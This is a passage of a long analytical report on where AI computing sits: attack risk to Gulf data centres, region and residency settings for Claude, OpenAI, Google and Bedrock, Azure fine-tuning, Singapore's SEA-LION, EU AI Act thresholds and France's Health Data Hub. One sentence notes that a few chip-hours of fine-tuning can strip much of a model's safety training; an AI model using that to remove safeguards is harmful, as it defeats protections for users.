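Many customers resumed operations long before the data centres were working again. Careem, a ride-hailing and delivery company in Dubai, moved its systems to another region overnight. Kong, a software company, told customers to switch to its sites in the EU, Australia, India or the United States (*Major outage in Konnect Middle East region*, 2026). By September, most AWS customers had re-established their operations elsewhere.

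A move like Careem's is possible because data are quick to copy. A company with 50 terabytes of records (4 × 10^14 bits) and a connection of 10 gigabits per second needs

4 × 10^14 ÷ 10^10 = 40,000 seconds

or about 11 hours. It also needs a copy that it can still reach. MongoDB, a database company, warned in MongoDB's *Impaired Cluster Operations* (2026) that its customers' workloads in Bahrain could not be changed, moved or restored from backup through its service.

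| What customers or Amazon had in the region | What happened to it |
|---|---|
| Services with reachable data or a distant backup | Customers restarted them in other regions, in one case overnight |
| Databases that MongoDB ran in Bahrain | Still stuck at least two months after the strikes |
| Data stored only in one damaged UAE zone | Lost |
| Buildings, power equipment and servers | Amazon was still replacing them after six months |

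These were general cloud regions, and Careem needed only a small share of another region's machines. A frontier campus would be harder to replace. The weights would be safe if the developer regularly sent copies abroad, which takes minutes, or perhaps a few times longer for a full saved state of a training run. But if the campus were lost, a training run or a busy inference service would need 200 MW of suitable chips somewhere else. Justin Copie, who runs an Amazon partner company, told Haranas that people underestimate how scarce such capacity is.

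Chips are partly tied to a place. Brookings notes that an Nvidia H100 is portable enough to smuggle, while some very large chips are much harder to steal. The owner of an undamaged data centre could in principle fly its chips out, leaving the power plant and substation behind. The owner would need American permission to take the chips to many countries, and a new site with spare power, which is what developers came to the Gulf to find.

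### Building under threat of attack

In April Iran's armed forces released a video threatening Stargate UAE, with a map of its supposed location. Two people confirmed to Reuters (via The Straits Times) that the site is near Al Dhafra Air Base, which hosts American troops.

The UAE's plans changed as a result, according to the six anonymous sources in that report. The 5-gigawatt project will probably become a network of data centres around the country instead of one 26 km² campus. Officials are considering several kinds of protection:

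- drone and missile interceptors, and equipment to jam drones
- underground buildings, and sites inside mountains for military and other sensitive data
- blast-resistant concrete
- extra backup power and cooling

The first phase is going ahead with some of these changes. G42 says work is progressing as planned and that it keeps the project's details under review. Reuters could not find out how close the new plan is to final or what it would cost.

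Spreading the sites out should do little harm to training, because distances within the UAE are shorter than in NVIDIA's two-site test. Dispersal makes a single strike less damaging but leaves more sites to defend. Brookings doubts that hardening can reliably protect a site from sustained attacks by cheap drones, partly because an attacker can aim at the cooling equipment, transformers or generators instead of the chips.

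Saudi projects also continued. DataVolt and Humain broke ground at NEOM in August, five months after the strikes. NEOM is across the Arabian Peninsula from Iran but still within range of its missiles.

The risk of attack is large enough to cancel out the savings from cheap electricity. Suppose a 200 MW site is worth $7.6 billion, by Epoch AI's rule, and its power is $30 per megawatt-hour cheaper than at an American site. Including cooling, it uses about 2.1 million megawatt-hours a year, so it saves about $63 million. A 0.8% yearly chance of losing the whole site would cost about as much on average. Ordinary commercial property insurance usually excludes war, so the owner has to buy separate cover or carry that risk. The expected loss shrinks over time because most of the site's value is in chips that depreciate quickly. Even so, a developer needs a better reason than cheap power to build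 there, and the most plausible one is getting capacity sooner.

### Who depends on whom

Brookings is more worried about what happens if the Gulf campuses succeed. Its argument starts from how slow large training clusters are to replace. If a significant part of American AI came to depend on sites abroad, a host government could use that during a diplomatic dispute or a crisis, and the United States would have no quick substitute. It might also find itself obliged to defend the country that hosts them. Brookings compares this to the world's reliance on Taiwan for advanced chips, but thinks AI data centres are unlikely to become as concentrated. (Google's charitable arm funds the project, and Google has a $10 billion partnership with Humain, according to Latitude Media.)

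Gulf governments appear to want this kind of influence. The Middle East Institute writes that they see energy and computing together as a source of "new geo-economic leverage". Marks reports in *The Landlord Question* that Saudi Arabia is considering an exchange for computing power that would let it influence long-term prices, roughly as OPEC does for oil.

The case against Brookings is that the hosts currently depend on the United States far more than it depends on them. They need American licences for each new generation of chips. They also rely on foreign partners such as OpenAI and Oracle to use and run the sites, as Al-Eqtisadiah acknowledges. The UAE has invested in American data centres, and Washington could restrict those investments in a dispute. A site that sells all its computing abroad, like DataVolt's, has no domestic customers to rely on if foreign ones leave.

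The financing of the buildings also favours the Americans. If OpenAI rents capacity at Stargate UAE, as it does almost everywhere else, leaving would mean spending money and time to find 200 MW elsewhere. G42 and its backers would be left with empty buildings and a power supply they can't move.

For now the counter-argument is clearly stronger, since the Abu Dhabi campus isn't yet running anything. If it reaches 5 gigawatts, it would have about a third as much IT power as all 99 sites that Epoch AI tracks today combined, and Brookings' warning would be much more serious. American leverage is greatest before a shipment of chips, because Washington can refuse to send more but can't switch off those already delivered. A host country that wanted to use its leverage would do best to act just after a large delivery, when it could go a few years without another.

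The balance also depends on whether the Gulf states have another supplier. Martin notes that Chinese technology companies are lining up to do business in Saudi Arabia, but Huawei can't yet make enough advanced chips for China, let alone for export. If it could, an American threat to withhold licences would be much weaker.

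## Claude's region setting and where a model answers its users

The companies that left Amazon's damaged Gulf regions had to copy their data and restart their systems on another continent. A customer that only wants answers from a model can change continents far more easily. Anthropic's developer service, which companies use to build Claude into their products, has a region setting named `inference_geo`. It has two possible values, and a customer can choose between them for each request.

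### The setting and its price

According to Anthropic's *Data residency*, setting Claude's region to "us" keeps inference on machines in the United States. The default, "global", lets Anthropic run the model anywhere it has capacity. Each response shows where the model ran, and an administrator can block "global" for a whole team.

Anthropic charges 10% more to run Claude 4.6 and later models only in the United States. For Claude Opus 4.8, the US-only setting raises the price from $5 to $5.50 per million input tokens and from $25 to $27.50 per million output tokens. A company that sends a billion tokens a month and receives 200 million would pay $10,000 with global routing and $11,000 with the US-only setting.

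Claude's region setting has no option for Europe or Asia, so a European company that needs Claude to run in Europe has to buy it through a cloud provider such as Amazon. A separate setting controls where data is stored, and its only option is the United States. A Japanese company that keeps the defaults therefore stores its data in the United States, while the model may answer from somewhere else.

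### What other providers do

OpenAI offers ten places to store data but will run inference locally, on request, in only three of them: the United States, Europe (the European Economic Area plus Switzerland) and the UAE. A customer that picks Japan or Australia gets local storage, but OpenAI may process the data elsewhere. The UAE option covers three models, all older than GPT-6. VentureBeat's *OpenAI now lets enterprises choose where to host their data* reported in 2025 that OpenAI guaranteed local inference only in the United States.

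Google sells access to its Gemini models and to Claude through endpoints, the addresses where customers send requests. An endpoint can cover one region, the whole United States or EU, or the world. Google Cloud warns customers with location requirements against using the global endpoint because they "can't control or know" which region handles a request.

Amazon's model service, Bedrock, lets customers route requests within a geography or worldwide. According to AWS's *Global cross-Region inference*, a globally routed request carries the region label "unspecified", so companies that block unapproved regions by name have to allow that label before global routing works.

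| Service | If the customer sets no limit | Where the customer can hold inference | Extra cost of holding it there |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic (Claude) | Anywhere | United States | 10%, Claude 4.6 and later |
| OpenAI | Anywhere | United States, Europe, UAE | 10%, models released since 5 March 2026 |
| Google Cloud (Gemini 3.5 Flash) | Customer picks an endpoint | One region, or a group of regions | 10% |
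| Amazon Bedrock | Customer picks a route | A geography such as the EU, Japan or Australia | About 10% |

Google Cloud's *Cost of building and deploying AI models in Agent Platform* lists $1.50 per million input tokens for global use and $1.65 for non-global use. Earlier, when Google Cloud introduced a global endpoint for Claude, it said the price was the same as for regional endpoints.

Four companies with different chips and data centres probably did not arrive separately at a cost difference of exactly 10%. The figure looks more like a convention, and part of it may be a charge on customers who have no choice for legal reasons. It still shows that providers value being able to move requests, since they give up revenue to do so. AWS's *Amazon Bedrock now supports Global Cross-Region inference for Anthropic Claude Sonnet 4* (2025) gives the reason as unplanned bursts of traffic, which one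 region might not have enough chips to handle.

### Does inference have to be near the user?

Data centre projects often rest on the claim that it matters how close a model runs to its users, as when the UAE advertises "latency-friendly" services to half the world. *Network Edge Inference for Large Language Models* (2026) argues more generally for running models near their users, because nearby machines avoid long network trips, keep sensitive data local and can work without a connection.

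By the fibre formula, a round trip to a server 6,000 km away takes 60 milliseconds, and one to a server 16,000 km away takes 160. Artificial Analysis, an independent testing company, measures how long models take to begin an answer. The table uses its *GPT-6 Astra*, *Claude Fable 5.2 (max)* and *Comparison of AI Models across Intelligence, Performance, and Price*, and adds the proportion by which each distance would lengthen the wait. "Effort" is how long the model reasons before it answers.

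| Model | Wait before the answer starts | Added by 6,000 km | Added by 16,000 km |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, July 2026 | 0.35 s | 17% | 46% |
| GPT-6 Astra, low effort | 3.07 s | 2% | 5% |
| GPT-6 Astra, medium effort | 5.91 s | 1% | 3% |
| GPT-6 Astra, maximum effort | 200 s | 0.03% | 0.08% |
| Claude Fable 5.2, maximum effort | 232 s | 0.03% | 0.07% |

For a frontier model that reasons first, distance hardly matters. It matters for small, fast models that answer at once.

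A long prompt can also delay an answer more than distance does. Epoch AI timed models on long prompts with reasoning turned off. Each extra 10,000 tokens, perhaps 15 pages of text, added about 0.13 seconds for Claude Sonnet 5 and 0.22 seconds for Claude Opus 5. A round trip across the Atlantic therefore adds about as much time as four more pages in a prompt to Opus 5. With a prompt of about 850,000 tokens, GPT-6 Sol took 17 seconds to start answering.

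Real routes are slower than the fibre formula, because cables bend, and equipment along the way adds delay. *SkyWalker* (2025) puts the usual addition for crossing regions at up to 200 milliseconds, and *GORGO* (2026) gives a range from 10 milliseconds to a full second. A blogger tested the effect directly in April 2026. chaosreload's *Amazon Bedrock Cross-Region Inference Profile 实测* reports 1,260 short requests to two models from six Amazon regions, some with global routing and some confined to the local geography. These are the typical differences for Claude Sonnet 4.6:

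| Request sent from | Extra wait for first output with global routing | Extra time for the whole answer |
|---|---|---|
| Northern Virginia | None | None |
| Frankfurt | 181 ms | 315 ms |
| Tokyo | 325 ms | 496 ms |
| Sydney | 326 ms | 387 ms |

Complete answers took between 2.2 and 2.8 seconds, so a company in Tokyo could save about 10% on price by accepting answers that were roughly a fifth slower. The test used only a few dozen requests per route, so its figures for the very slowest requests mean little. Global routing added no delay in Virginia but a third of a second in Tokyo, so the "global" requests were probably running in the United States. The responses didn't include the model's location, so this is inferred from the timings, but it suggests that requests allowed to run anywhere tend to run in the United States.

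### A voice conversation

People talking to each other usually leave a gap of about 200 milliseconds between speakers. Before a voice assistant can reply, it has to detect that the user has finished, start an answer and turn the first words into sound. If these steps take 300, 350 and 100 milliseconds, the assistant replies after 750 milliseconds when it is close enough to the user for network delay to be negligible. The 350 milliseconds is the time for the fastest model in the table, and the other two figures are assumptions.

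| Where the assistant runs | Total gap |
|---|---|
| Next door | 750 ms |
| 6,000 km away | 810 ms |
| 16,000 km away | 910 ms |
| Tokyo user, global routing as measured | 1,075 ms |

At 16,000 km the gap grows by a fifth, and with the delay that chaosreload measured from Tokyo it grows by more than 40%. The user would notice the longer gap. The delay is worse if the software that coordinates the conversation is near the user and all three steps run abroad, because the sound or text then crosses the ocean three times, which takes almost half a second at 160 milliseconds per crossing.

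Voice services need a data centre fairly near their callers, but a distance of 2,000 km adds only 20 milliseconds, which nobody would hear. One site in Frankfurt could therefore serve callers from Lisbon to Helsinki. Voice is a reason to have data centres on each continent, but a poor reason to have one in each country.

Driving allows much less delay. A car at 100 km/h travels 4.4 metres in 160 milliseconds, and its connection may drop. Even a nearby data centre is not good enough, so the model that steers has to run in the car. *InFactPlanner* (2026) forecasts that robots, factories and similar uses will create demand for many small and medium-sized data centres alongside the giant ones. That could happen, but these uses take up little of frontier developers' computing today.

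### An agent that makes 100 calls

An agent is a model that works through a task in many steps, such as reading files, running code and checking the result. If the software directing it runs on the user's machine and calls the model 100 times, the number of round trips, m, in Luo and Yang's formula is 100. The network then adds 6 seconds at 6,000 km and 16 seconds at 16,000 km.

A delay of sixteen seconds would be terrible in a conversation, but it matters less for agents, which are already slow. On the tasks in Artificial Analysis' main index, GPT-6 Astra takes an average of 3.1 minutes at low effort and 19.2 at maximum, and Claude Fable 5.2 takes 44.1. If such a task needed 100 calls, the longer distance would add 9% to the shortest of these times and 0.6% to the longest. The user can also avoid nearly all of the delay by running the agent's software next to the model. OpenAI, for example,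 offers hosted containers where an agent can run its code, so only the instructions and the result have to cross the ocean.

An agent does need to keep returning to the same site, because the site that handled its earlier calls has most of its history in cache. By the hundredth call, that history may be 100,000 tokens long. *GORGO* gives the example of a cache that covers 90% of such a prompt, leaving 10,000 tokens to process. By Epoch AI's timings for Claude Sonnet 5, that saves about 1.2 seconds a call. If every prompt were that long, the cache would save almost two minutes over 100 calls, seven times the delay that distance adds. A provider should therefore leave the agent on a distant site that has its history rather than move it to a nearby one that doesn't.

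Voice therefore needs inference to run moderately close to users, while the 100-call agent barely needs it to be close at all. As more AI work shifts from chat to agents, there is less technical reason to run inference near users.

### What else ties inference to a place

Contracts are probably the strongest tie to a place. Hospitals, banks and insurers often promise their own customers that data will stay in a country or region, and they pass that requirement on to their AI providers. Regional settings exist largely for these businesses, but the settings cover less than they may seem to. OpenAI's residency excludes what it calls system data, such as billing records and usage statistics. Anthropic's *Enable US-only inference for your organization* notes that when Claude works with a connected service such as Slack, that service may process the data outside the United States. Residency also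 doesn't settle which governments can demand the stored data, because that depends more on law than on location.

Governments can also set location terms in their contracts, with less room for negotiation. A standard clause in US Defense Department cloud contracts has long required suppliers to keep government data in the United States unless an official agrees otherwise in writing. Amazon runs a separate European Sovereign Cloud where, according to its documentation, services can differ from those in its ordinary regions. A government that buys a lot of AI can use contract terms to bring inference onto its territory without passing a law, if it accepts higher prices and sometimes older models.

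Spare capacity can be a reason to answer users from farther away. Martin and Dogar found that answers from Amazon's London region slowed during the British working day, while those from Mumbai stayed fairly steady. They also built a system in which a small model on idle chips in a quieter data centre guesses the next few words and the large model checks them. In a test between sites on the US east coast, this moved half of the guessing away from the busy site and still produced answers slightly faster. The advantage shrinks with distance, because every wrong guess adds a round trip between the sites.

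Moving the computing may also help the local power grid. *Certificates without Electrons?* (Golden, Balasubramanian and Balasubramanian, 2026) compared areas around AI data centres with similar areas before and after the release of large models. It found more power cuts near the data centres, and wholesale electricity prices up to 25% higher in the worst-affected zone of the grid that serves much of the eastern United States. In its projections, relocating the work eased these effects substantially. Release dates are only a rough guide to when the computing happened, so the direction of the result is more reliable than its size.

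### How much of the computing is inference

Epoch AI estimates that inference accounted for roughly half of OpenAI's spending on computing in 2025 and about 40% of Anthropic's. These are the best public figures, but they are very uncertain.

One problem is the definition. Reinforcement learning also relies on inference, which took up 20 of the 28 server nodes in the Olmo 3 project. Suppose that half of OpenAI's research and training computing went to reinforcement learning and that the same ratio applied. Inference in the technical sense would then take

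50% + (50% × ½ × 20/28) ≈ 68%

of everything. Nobody outside the company knows whether half is right.

The figures also cover two developers in one year. They leave out the open-weight models that other companies run for themselves, and counting those would raise the world's share. *InFactPlanner* cites a finding that inference causes over half of a language model's lifetime carbon emissions, but that finding describes the life of one model. Emissions also depend on the local power supply as well as on computing. Golden and colleagues considered basing their estimates on what runs inside each data centre but gave up because companies don't publish that information.

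A fair guess for late 2026 is that answering customers takes 40% to 60% of frontier developers' computing. Adding the practice answers could bring the total close to 70%. Most of that work could run in another country if the developer has chips there and trusts the site to keep its model weights secure.

The law mostly covers training. *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) reviews rules that set thresholds for training compute, including 10^25 operations in the EU AI Act and 10^26 in a since-revoked US executive order. None of them counts inference. This leaves a gap, because a developer can get better results from a smaller model by letting it reason for longer or try a problem many times. Some researchers it reviews want cloud providers to verify their customers' identities and keep records. Ansari thinks the same duties could in principle apply to inference but would not be enough by themselves.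 They are also harder to carry out for inference, since a provider handles millions of small requests instead of a few very large jobs.

### Blocking a service

A government can also stop a service from reaching its population, wherever the chips are. On 31 March 2023 Italy's data protection authority announced an order that OpenAI stop processing Italians' data. OpenAI, which had no office in the EU, cut off Italian users almost immediately. It restored ChatGPT four weeks later, after adding clearer privacy notices, an age check and a way for Europeans to object to the use of their data in training. Italy got these changes without hosting any of the computing, because OpenAI wanted the Italian market and probably feared that other European regulators would follow.

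The same authority ordered a block on the Chinese developer DeepSeek in January 2025, with less effect. DeepSeek's companies had replied that they didn't operate in Italy and that European law didn't apply to them. The app disappeared from the Italian app stores, but DeepSeek had published its weights, so any Italian company with enough chips could still run the model itself. Ansari argues more generally that controls on cloud providers and platforms lose their effect once people can run a model on their own machines.

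Blocking works best against a closed model whose developer earns money in the country. Individuals can get around a block with software that disguises their location, but a bank can't rely on that for its customer service. A government also risks more by blocking a model now than it did in 2023, when four weeks without ChatGPT was an inconvenience. The same order today would interrupt software that many firms use all day.

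The developer loses only the profit it made in that country, because the chips that served Italian users can serve someone else a minute later. A host state also gains little by ordering a local data centre to stop answering foreign users. With global routing, their requests would go to a data centre in another country, and if that site had spare chips, most of those users wouldn't notice.

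## Azure's regional and global fine-tuning services

Azure, Microsoft's cloud service, has sold fine-tuning of OpenAI's models in a regional version, which keeps the customer's data in one region, and in cheaper versions that can run anywhere. Fine-tuning jobs are small enough to run in almost any data centre, so if they are tied to a place, it is usually because of the data.

### What fine-tuning changes

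The customer supplies examples of what it wants, such as questions to its call centre paired with good answers. Software then trains the finished model on these examples, adjusting its weights much as in pretraining but with far less text. Microsoft's *Customize a model with fine-tuning* sets a minimum of 10 examples and recommends hundreds or thousands. Azure also offers training on pairs of better and worse answers, and reinforcement fine-tuning, in which a grader scores the model's attempts. The grader receives every attempt, so it may have to be inside the same border as the data.

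Full fine-tuning can change every weight in the model. Azure uses low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which freezes the original weights and trains small matrices, or tables of numbers, that the software adds to them. For one matrix of weights W:

W(new) = W + B × A

Suppose W has 5,000 rows and 5,000 columns, so it holds 25 million numbers. B has 5,000 rows and 16 columns, and A has 16 rows and 5,000 columns. Multiplied together they make a full 5,000 by 5,000 table, but they contain only

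5,000 × 16 + 16 × 5,000 = 160,000 numbers

or 0.64% as many as W. The 16 is the rank, which whoever sets up the job can choose. A low rank limits how much the model can change. It is usually enough to teach a tone, a format or a company's vocabulary, but often too little to teach a new language well. (Microsoft describes LoRA as approximating the original matrix with a simpler one, which is slightly misleading. Only the change is simple.)

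### Chips, hours and file size for one job

Take a model with 32 billion weights and a company with 10,000 examples of 1,000 tokens each. Going through them three times makes 30 million tokens. Training takes roughly six operations per weight for each token:

6 × 32 × 10^9 × 30 × 10^6 ≈ 5.8 × 10^18 operations

An H100 running at 30% of its peak speed does about 3 × 10^14 operations per second, so the job needs about 19,000 chip-seconds, or 5.3 chip-hours. The table assumes 16 bytes of memory for each weight being trained, 2 bytes for each frozen weight and 80 GB per chip.

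| | Full fine-tuning | LoRA, rank 16 |
|---|---|---|
| Weights that change | 32 billion | about 205 million |
| Memory needed, before working data | 512 GB | 67 GB |
| H100 chips | 8 (one server) | 2 |
| Time | 40 minutes | 2.7 hours |
| File to save | 64 GB | 0.4 GB |

LoRA mainly saves memory and storage. It also skips some of the arithmetic for the frozen weights, so 2.7 hours is an upper estimate. According to Microsoft's guide, jobs take "minutes to hours".

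At an assumed $4 per chip-hour, the computing costs about $21. In early 2026, Azure charged about $1.50 to $25 per million tokens to train OpenAI's models, or $45 to $750 for this job. Microsoft then charges by the hour to host the adapted model, even if nobody uses it, so a small customer can easily pay more to run the model than to train it. CloudPriceCheck's *Azure OpenAI Service Pricing (2026)* lists a hosting price of $1.70 an hour for GPT-4.1-nano, one of the smallest models, or about $1,240 a month.

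Distance hardly matters because the files are small. The examples come to about 40 MB and the LoRA file to 0.4 GB, so a 10-gigabit link could send both across the world in under a second.

### What each tier promises

Azure has three training tiers, with different terms on location:

| Tier | Where training runs | Data and weights | Price |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | The customer's region: North Central US, East US 2 or Sweden Central | Stay in the region | Highest |
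| Global | Wherever Microsoft has capacity | Microsoft may copy both to another region | Lower per token |
| Developer (preview) | On idle chips, with interruptions | No residency promise | Half the Global price |

Customers buy Global training through the region where they have their account, but the training may happen elsewhere. Microsoft launched the tier in May 2025 in 12 more regions, including Japan East, Brazil South and Germany West Central, according to *Azure OpenAI Fine Tuning is Everywhere* (davevoutila, 2025), a post on the company's blog. By April 2026 customers could start a Global job for o4-mini, an OpenAI reasoning model, from 13 regions (Microsoft, 2026). A Japanese bank can buy Global training from Japan, but it can't get a promise that its records will stay there. A German company that only needs to keep its data in the EU can train in Sweden.

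Microsoft's blog post also mentions strict "eyes-off" privacy rules. These govern who may look at the data, so a customer who needs it stored in a particular place may also need a residency promise. The location of the weights matters too, because a model can memorise parts of its training examples. A hospital that can't send patient records abroad should probably assume it can't send a model trained on them abroad either.

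Microsoft's guide lists no Standard regions for the open-weight models it offers, including a Qwen model from Alibaba and Meta's Llama 3.3. Microsoft's *Azure OpenAI Service pricing overview*, which is a few months newer, lists regional prices for gpt-oss-20b, a small open-weight model from OpenAI, and prices for keeping it within the EU or the United States. A customer with strict rules could also download an open-weight model and train it on its own machines.

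### The services are closing

OpenAI is ending fine-tuning on its own platform. It stopped accepting new fine-tuning customers in May 2026, and its remaining customers can't start jobs after 6 January 2027.

Azure's service will last longer, but mostly for customers who already use it. On the schedule Microsoft had published by June 2026, GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and o4-mini all retired in October. Existing customers can keep training them until at least April 2027 and run the fine-tuned models until October 2027. New customers can't train them, so they have only the open-weight models unless Microsoft has since added others. The dates could move again. In February 2026, *Announcing extended support for Fine Tuning gpt-4o and gpt-4o-mini* (davevoutila, 2026) gave the end of September as the earliest date for ending GPT-4o training, and Microsoft later postponed that date by six months.

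A fine-tuned closed model is tied to its vendor at least as much as to a region. The customer can take its training examples elsewhere, and Microsoft invited OpenAI's customers to do so using their existing code. But when OpenAI shuts down a base model, it also shuts down the fine-tuned versions, and the customer has to repeat the fine-tuning on another model.

### When the data can't leave

Chinese developers that rented chips in South-East Asia still had to adapt models to their Chinese clients' private data at home, according to industry insiders cited in *China's tech giants take AI model training offshore to tap Nvidia chips* (2025), an Irish Times reprint of a Financial Times report. The companies didn't comment. Chinese law is less strict than the insiders suggest, since it allows some transfers after official review. Their account is still plausible, because few clients would wait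 for a review to save a few hours of computing.

The solution was to bring the weights to the data in China. The work that has to stay in China also needs the fewest chips. At 5.3 chip-hours each, a thousand fine-tuning jobs a day would keep about 220 H100s busy, a tiny fraction of the capacity at Huawei's Horinger site. The US rule of November 2026 makes renting chips abroad much harder but does little to stop fine-tuning in China.

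A Chinese hospital couldn't do the same with a closed American model, because the developer would have to hand over the weights. A customer whose data can't leave needs either a provider that trains locally or a model it can download.

A data law can cheaply keep fine-tuning in the country, but it gives the government little leverage over frontier developers. A few hundred chips are easy to replace, and a developer can stop serving the country's clients without affecting the training run behind its model. The law has more effect on which models local companies choose.

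### Singapore's SEA-LION

SEA-LION is a family of open models for South-East Asian languages from AI Singapore, Singapore's national AI programme. TechNode's *Singapore’s national AI program drops Meta model and switches to Alibaba’s Qwen* (November 2025) reported that the programme had moved from Meta's models to Qwen3-32B, an Alibaba model trained on 36 trillion tokens. Alibaba Cloud said the new version of SEA-LION was trained on another 100 billion tokens of South-East Asian text. AI Singapore supplied regional data and evaluated the model.

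The headline overstates the switch, because Singapore added a Chinese supplier and kept its others. The paper *SEA-LION* describes earlier versions built on Meta's Llama and Google's Gemma, and IMDA's *National Multimodal LLM Programme*, a page from Singapore's media and technology regulator, still lists Gemma, Llama and Qwen as foundations. GovInsider's *What Singapore's SEA-LION teaches us about the makings of local-language AI* counts four foundations. Singapore has stayed with Qwen since then, though. AI Singapore's *Qwen-SEA-LION-v4.5-27B-IT* describes a newer version built on Qwen3.6-27B with funding from Singapore's National Research Foundation.

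The computing for the 2025 version was modest. By the same formula as before, 100 billion tokens come to

6 × 32 × 10^9 × 10^11 ≈ 1.9 × 10^22 operations

which 256 H100s could finish in about three days. That is over 3,000 times the example job, but only 0.28% of what Alibaba must have spent on pretraining, by the same formula. A small country can pay for that easily. It would struggle to pay for a new model of the same quality every year.

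Once Singapore has the weights, neither Alibaba nor the Chinese government can take them back. Alibaba Cloud's *Qwen-SEA-LION-v4 tops the SEA-HELM leaderboard* (2025) says the model runs on a laptop with 32 GB of memory. This must refer to a compressed copy, because the weights would need 64 GB at two bytes each. At four bits each, they would need only 16 GB.

Singapore still depends on others for the next model. If Alibaba stopped publishing weights, AI Singapore could keep using the old ones, but they would fall behind within a year or so. Building on models from several developers is a sensible way to reduce that risk. Alibaba Cloud also provided technical support for the 2025 version, so the project is weaker evidence than it looks that any country could do this alone.

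### When a modifier becomes a provider

Adapting someone else's model raises the question of who answers for the result. The EU's AI Act puts duties on the provider of a general-purpose model, such as documenting how it trained the model. In its 2025 guidelines, the European Commission says when a company that modifies a model becomes a provider itself. The principle, as the law firm Freshfields summarises it, is a significant change in the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. The Commission assumes such a change when

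computing used for the modification > ⅓ × computing used to train the original model

The threshold was still one third in an April 2026 copy of the European Commission's *General FAQ*, which describes crossing it as exceptional.

A modifier that doesn't know how much computation went into training the original model, and can't estimate it, uses a fixed limit instead. The limit is a third of 10^25 operations for models with systemic risk, roughly the most capable ones, and a hundred times lower, a third of 10^23, for others. Qwen3-32B probably took about 6.9 × 10^24 operations to pretrain, which is below the 10^25 at which the EU presumes systemic risk, so the figures below treat it as a model without systemic risk.

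| | Operations | Share of the original |
|---|---|---|
| The example job | 5.8 × 10^18 | 0.00008% |
| SEA-LION's 100 billion tokens | 1.9 × 10^22 | 0.28% |
| EU limit if the original is unknown | 3.3 × 10^22 | 0.5% |
| EU limit if the original is known | 2.3 × 10^24 | 33% |

SEA-LION is below both limits. If Alibaba hadn't published the number of tokens, the limit could have been about 70 times lower, and a project less than twice as large as Singapore's would have crossed it. Companies that adapt models for the European market therefore have a reason to prefer developers who publish how much training they did.

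The Stack's *Not sure if you've developed a general purpose AI model or not* quotes a Commission spokesperson as saying that companies making small modifications should not be "unduly burdened". That seems right for a firm that tunes a chatbot on its own manuals, but a small amount of computing can change a model a lot. A job of a few chip-hours can strip out much of a model's safety training. The principle might cover that kind of change, but a company that checks only its computing would conclude that it had no new duties. Moving the job to another country wouldn't affect the calculation, because the threshold counts operations wherever they happen.

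## The French health data platform and the law that follows stored data

Laws that keep private records in one country may also restrict which company can hold them. France has kept medical data for research on Microsoft's cloud since 2019, in data centres in France. It has been trying to move the data to a European provider since 2020, and the first stage is due around the end of 2026.

### A national store of medical data

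The Health Data Hub, officially the Plateforme des données de santé, gives researchers access to medical data. Parliament created it in July 2019, after a report on AI and health data described how hard it was for researchers to obtain records. It supports about 250 projects. Its most valuable source is the main database of the national health data system, which records what the public health insurer reimburses. InterHop (2020), a group that campaigned against the arrangement, puts the number of people whose data is involved at over 67 million.

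Each project gets a closed workspace with no internet connection. Researchers can analyse the data there, but can take out only anonymised results. They can bring in any model from the public library Hugging Face that passes a security filter, according to Plateforme des données de santé's *Fonctionnalités de la plateforme technologique* (2026). The platform also plans to put a language model inside the workspaces to help researchers write code. In both cases the model weights move into the workspace, where the records remain.

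The government chose Microsoft's Azure without a competitive tender, Emirates 24/7 reports. France's data protection authority, the CNIL, then refused to let the platform keep a permanent copy of the whole main database on Azure because of the reach of US law. When a project needs part of that database, the platform's staff have to send code to the health insurer, which runs the extraction. Much of the harm from the dispute has therefore been slower research.

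### How US law reaches a server in France

A government can claim authority over data based on where they are stored or on the nationality of the company that holds them. The US Congress took the second approach in the CLOUD Act of 2018, which it passed after Microsoft refused to give American prosecutors emails stored in Ireland. The Act requires cloud and communications providers subject to US jurisdiction to produce data in their "possession, custody, or control", whether the data are inside or outside the United States.

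A prosecutor gets a warrant from an American judge and serves it on the company. The company can ask the court to cancel the warrant, and has a specific ground for doing so if the customer is a foreigner living abroad and complying would break the law of a country that has signed an agreement with the United States. Unless the court cancels the warrant, the company has to hand over the data or risk being held in contempt. Under European data protection law, a foreign court's order is enforceable only if it rests on an international agreement, so the company may have to break one law or the other.

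US authorities could also obtain the data under surveillance law, which may matter more than the CLOUD Act for a national database. A warrant normally concerns a particular suspect, but surveillance law lets intelligence agencies collect foreigners' data for much broader purposes. The 18 plaintiffs who challenged the platform in 2020 relied mainly on surveillance law.

On 10 June 2025, Anton Carniaux, Microsoft France's director of public and legal affairs, testified under oath to a French Senate inquiry into public procurement. Asked to guarantee that Microsoft would never pass French citizens' data to the US authorities without French approval, he said he couldn't, but that it had never happened. No American provider could give that guarantee, so his answer is little evidence of how likely a US order for the data is. His statement that it had never happened is also limited evidence, because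 an employee in France may not know about a secret request to the parent company.

The same problem affects many countries that build data centres to gain control over their data. Richardson, Yi and colleagues (2025), in *How Sovereign Is Sovereign Compute?*, catalogued 775 data centre projects outside the United States, using data up to the third quarter of 2024. American companies operated 18% of the projects, which accounted for 48% of the total value. The researchers couldn't identify an operator for 36% of the value, so the true American share could be considerably higher. China also compels its companies to hand over data held abroad, so a Chinese-owned host would have given France a similar problem.

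### What the French courts accepted

The Conseil d'État, France's highest administrative court, has rejected three challenges connected with the platform. In October 2020 its judge found a risk that American intelligence agencies would request data, but not enough reason to suspend the platform, and asked the CNIL to ensure that any use of the platform was necessary (IAPP's *France's Council of State calls on CNIL to assist*). In June 2025 the court dismissed a case brought by the French cloud company Clever Cloud and others because the minister's letter they challenged only proposed a temporary arrangement (Conseil d'État, 2025).

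The fullest ruling is the Conseil d'État's *Association Les Licornes célestes et autres* of 20 March 2026. The CNIL had authorised the European Medicines Agency to study how common various diseases are in France, using data that the platform would extract and keep on Azure for up to three years. The court wrote that it could not completely exclude a US demand for these data through Microsoft's parent company, but it upheld the authorisation because of the safeguards and the three-year limit. The ruling covers one set of studies, and it doesn't show that the court would have accepted a permanent copy of the whole database.

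Laurent Vilbœuf, then the platform's interim director, described the safeguards to a parliamentary inquiry in March 2026 (Assemblée nationale's *Compte rendu n° 6* (2026)):

- The platform replaces people's identities with codes, twice.
- It encrypts stored data and data moving between its systems.
- Only its own employees operate it, and they can refuse access to Microsoft's engineers.

The codes are probably the most useful protection, since they still work if a foreign agency obtains the files. But a long medical history can identify someone even without a name. Someone who knows when a neighbour had two operations and gave birth might well find her record.

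### Encryption and sovereign clouds

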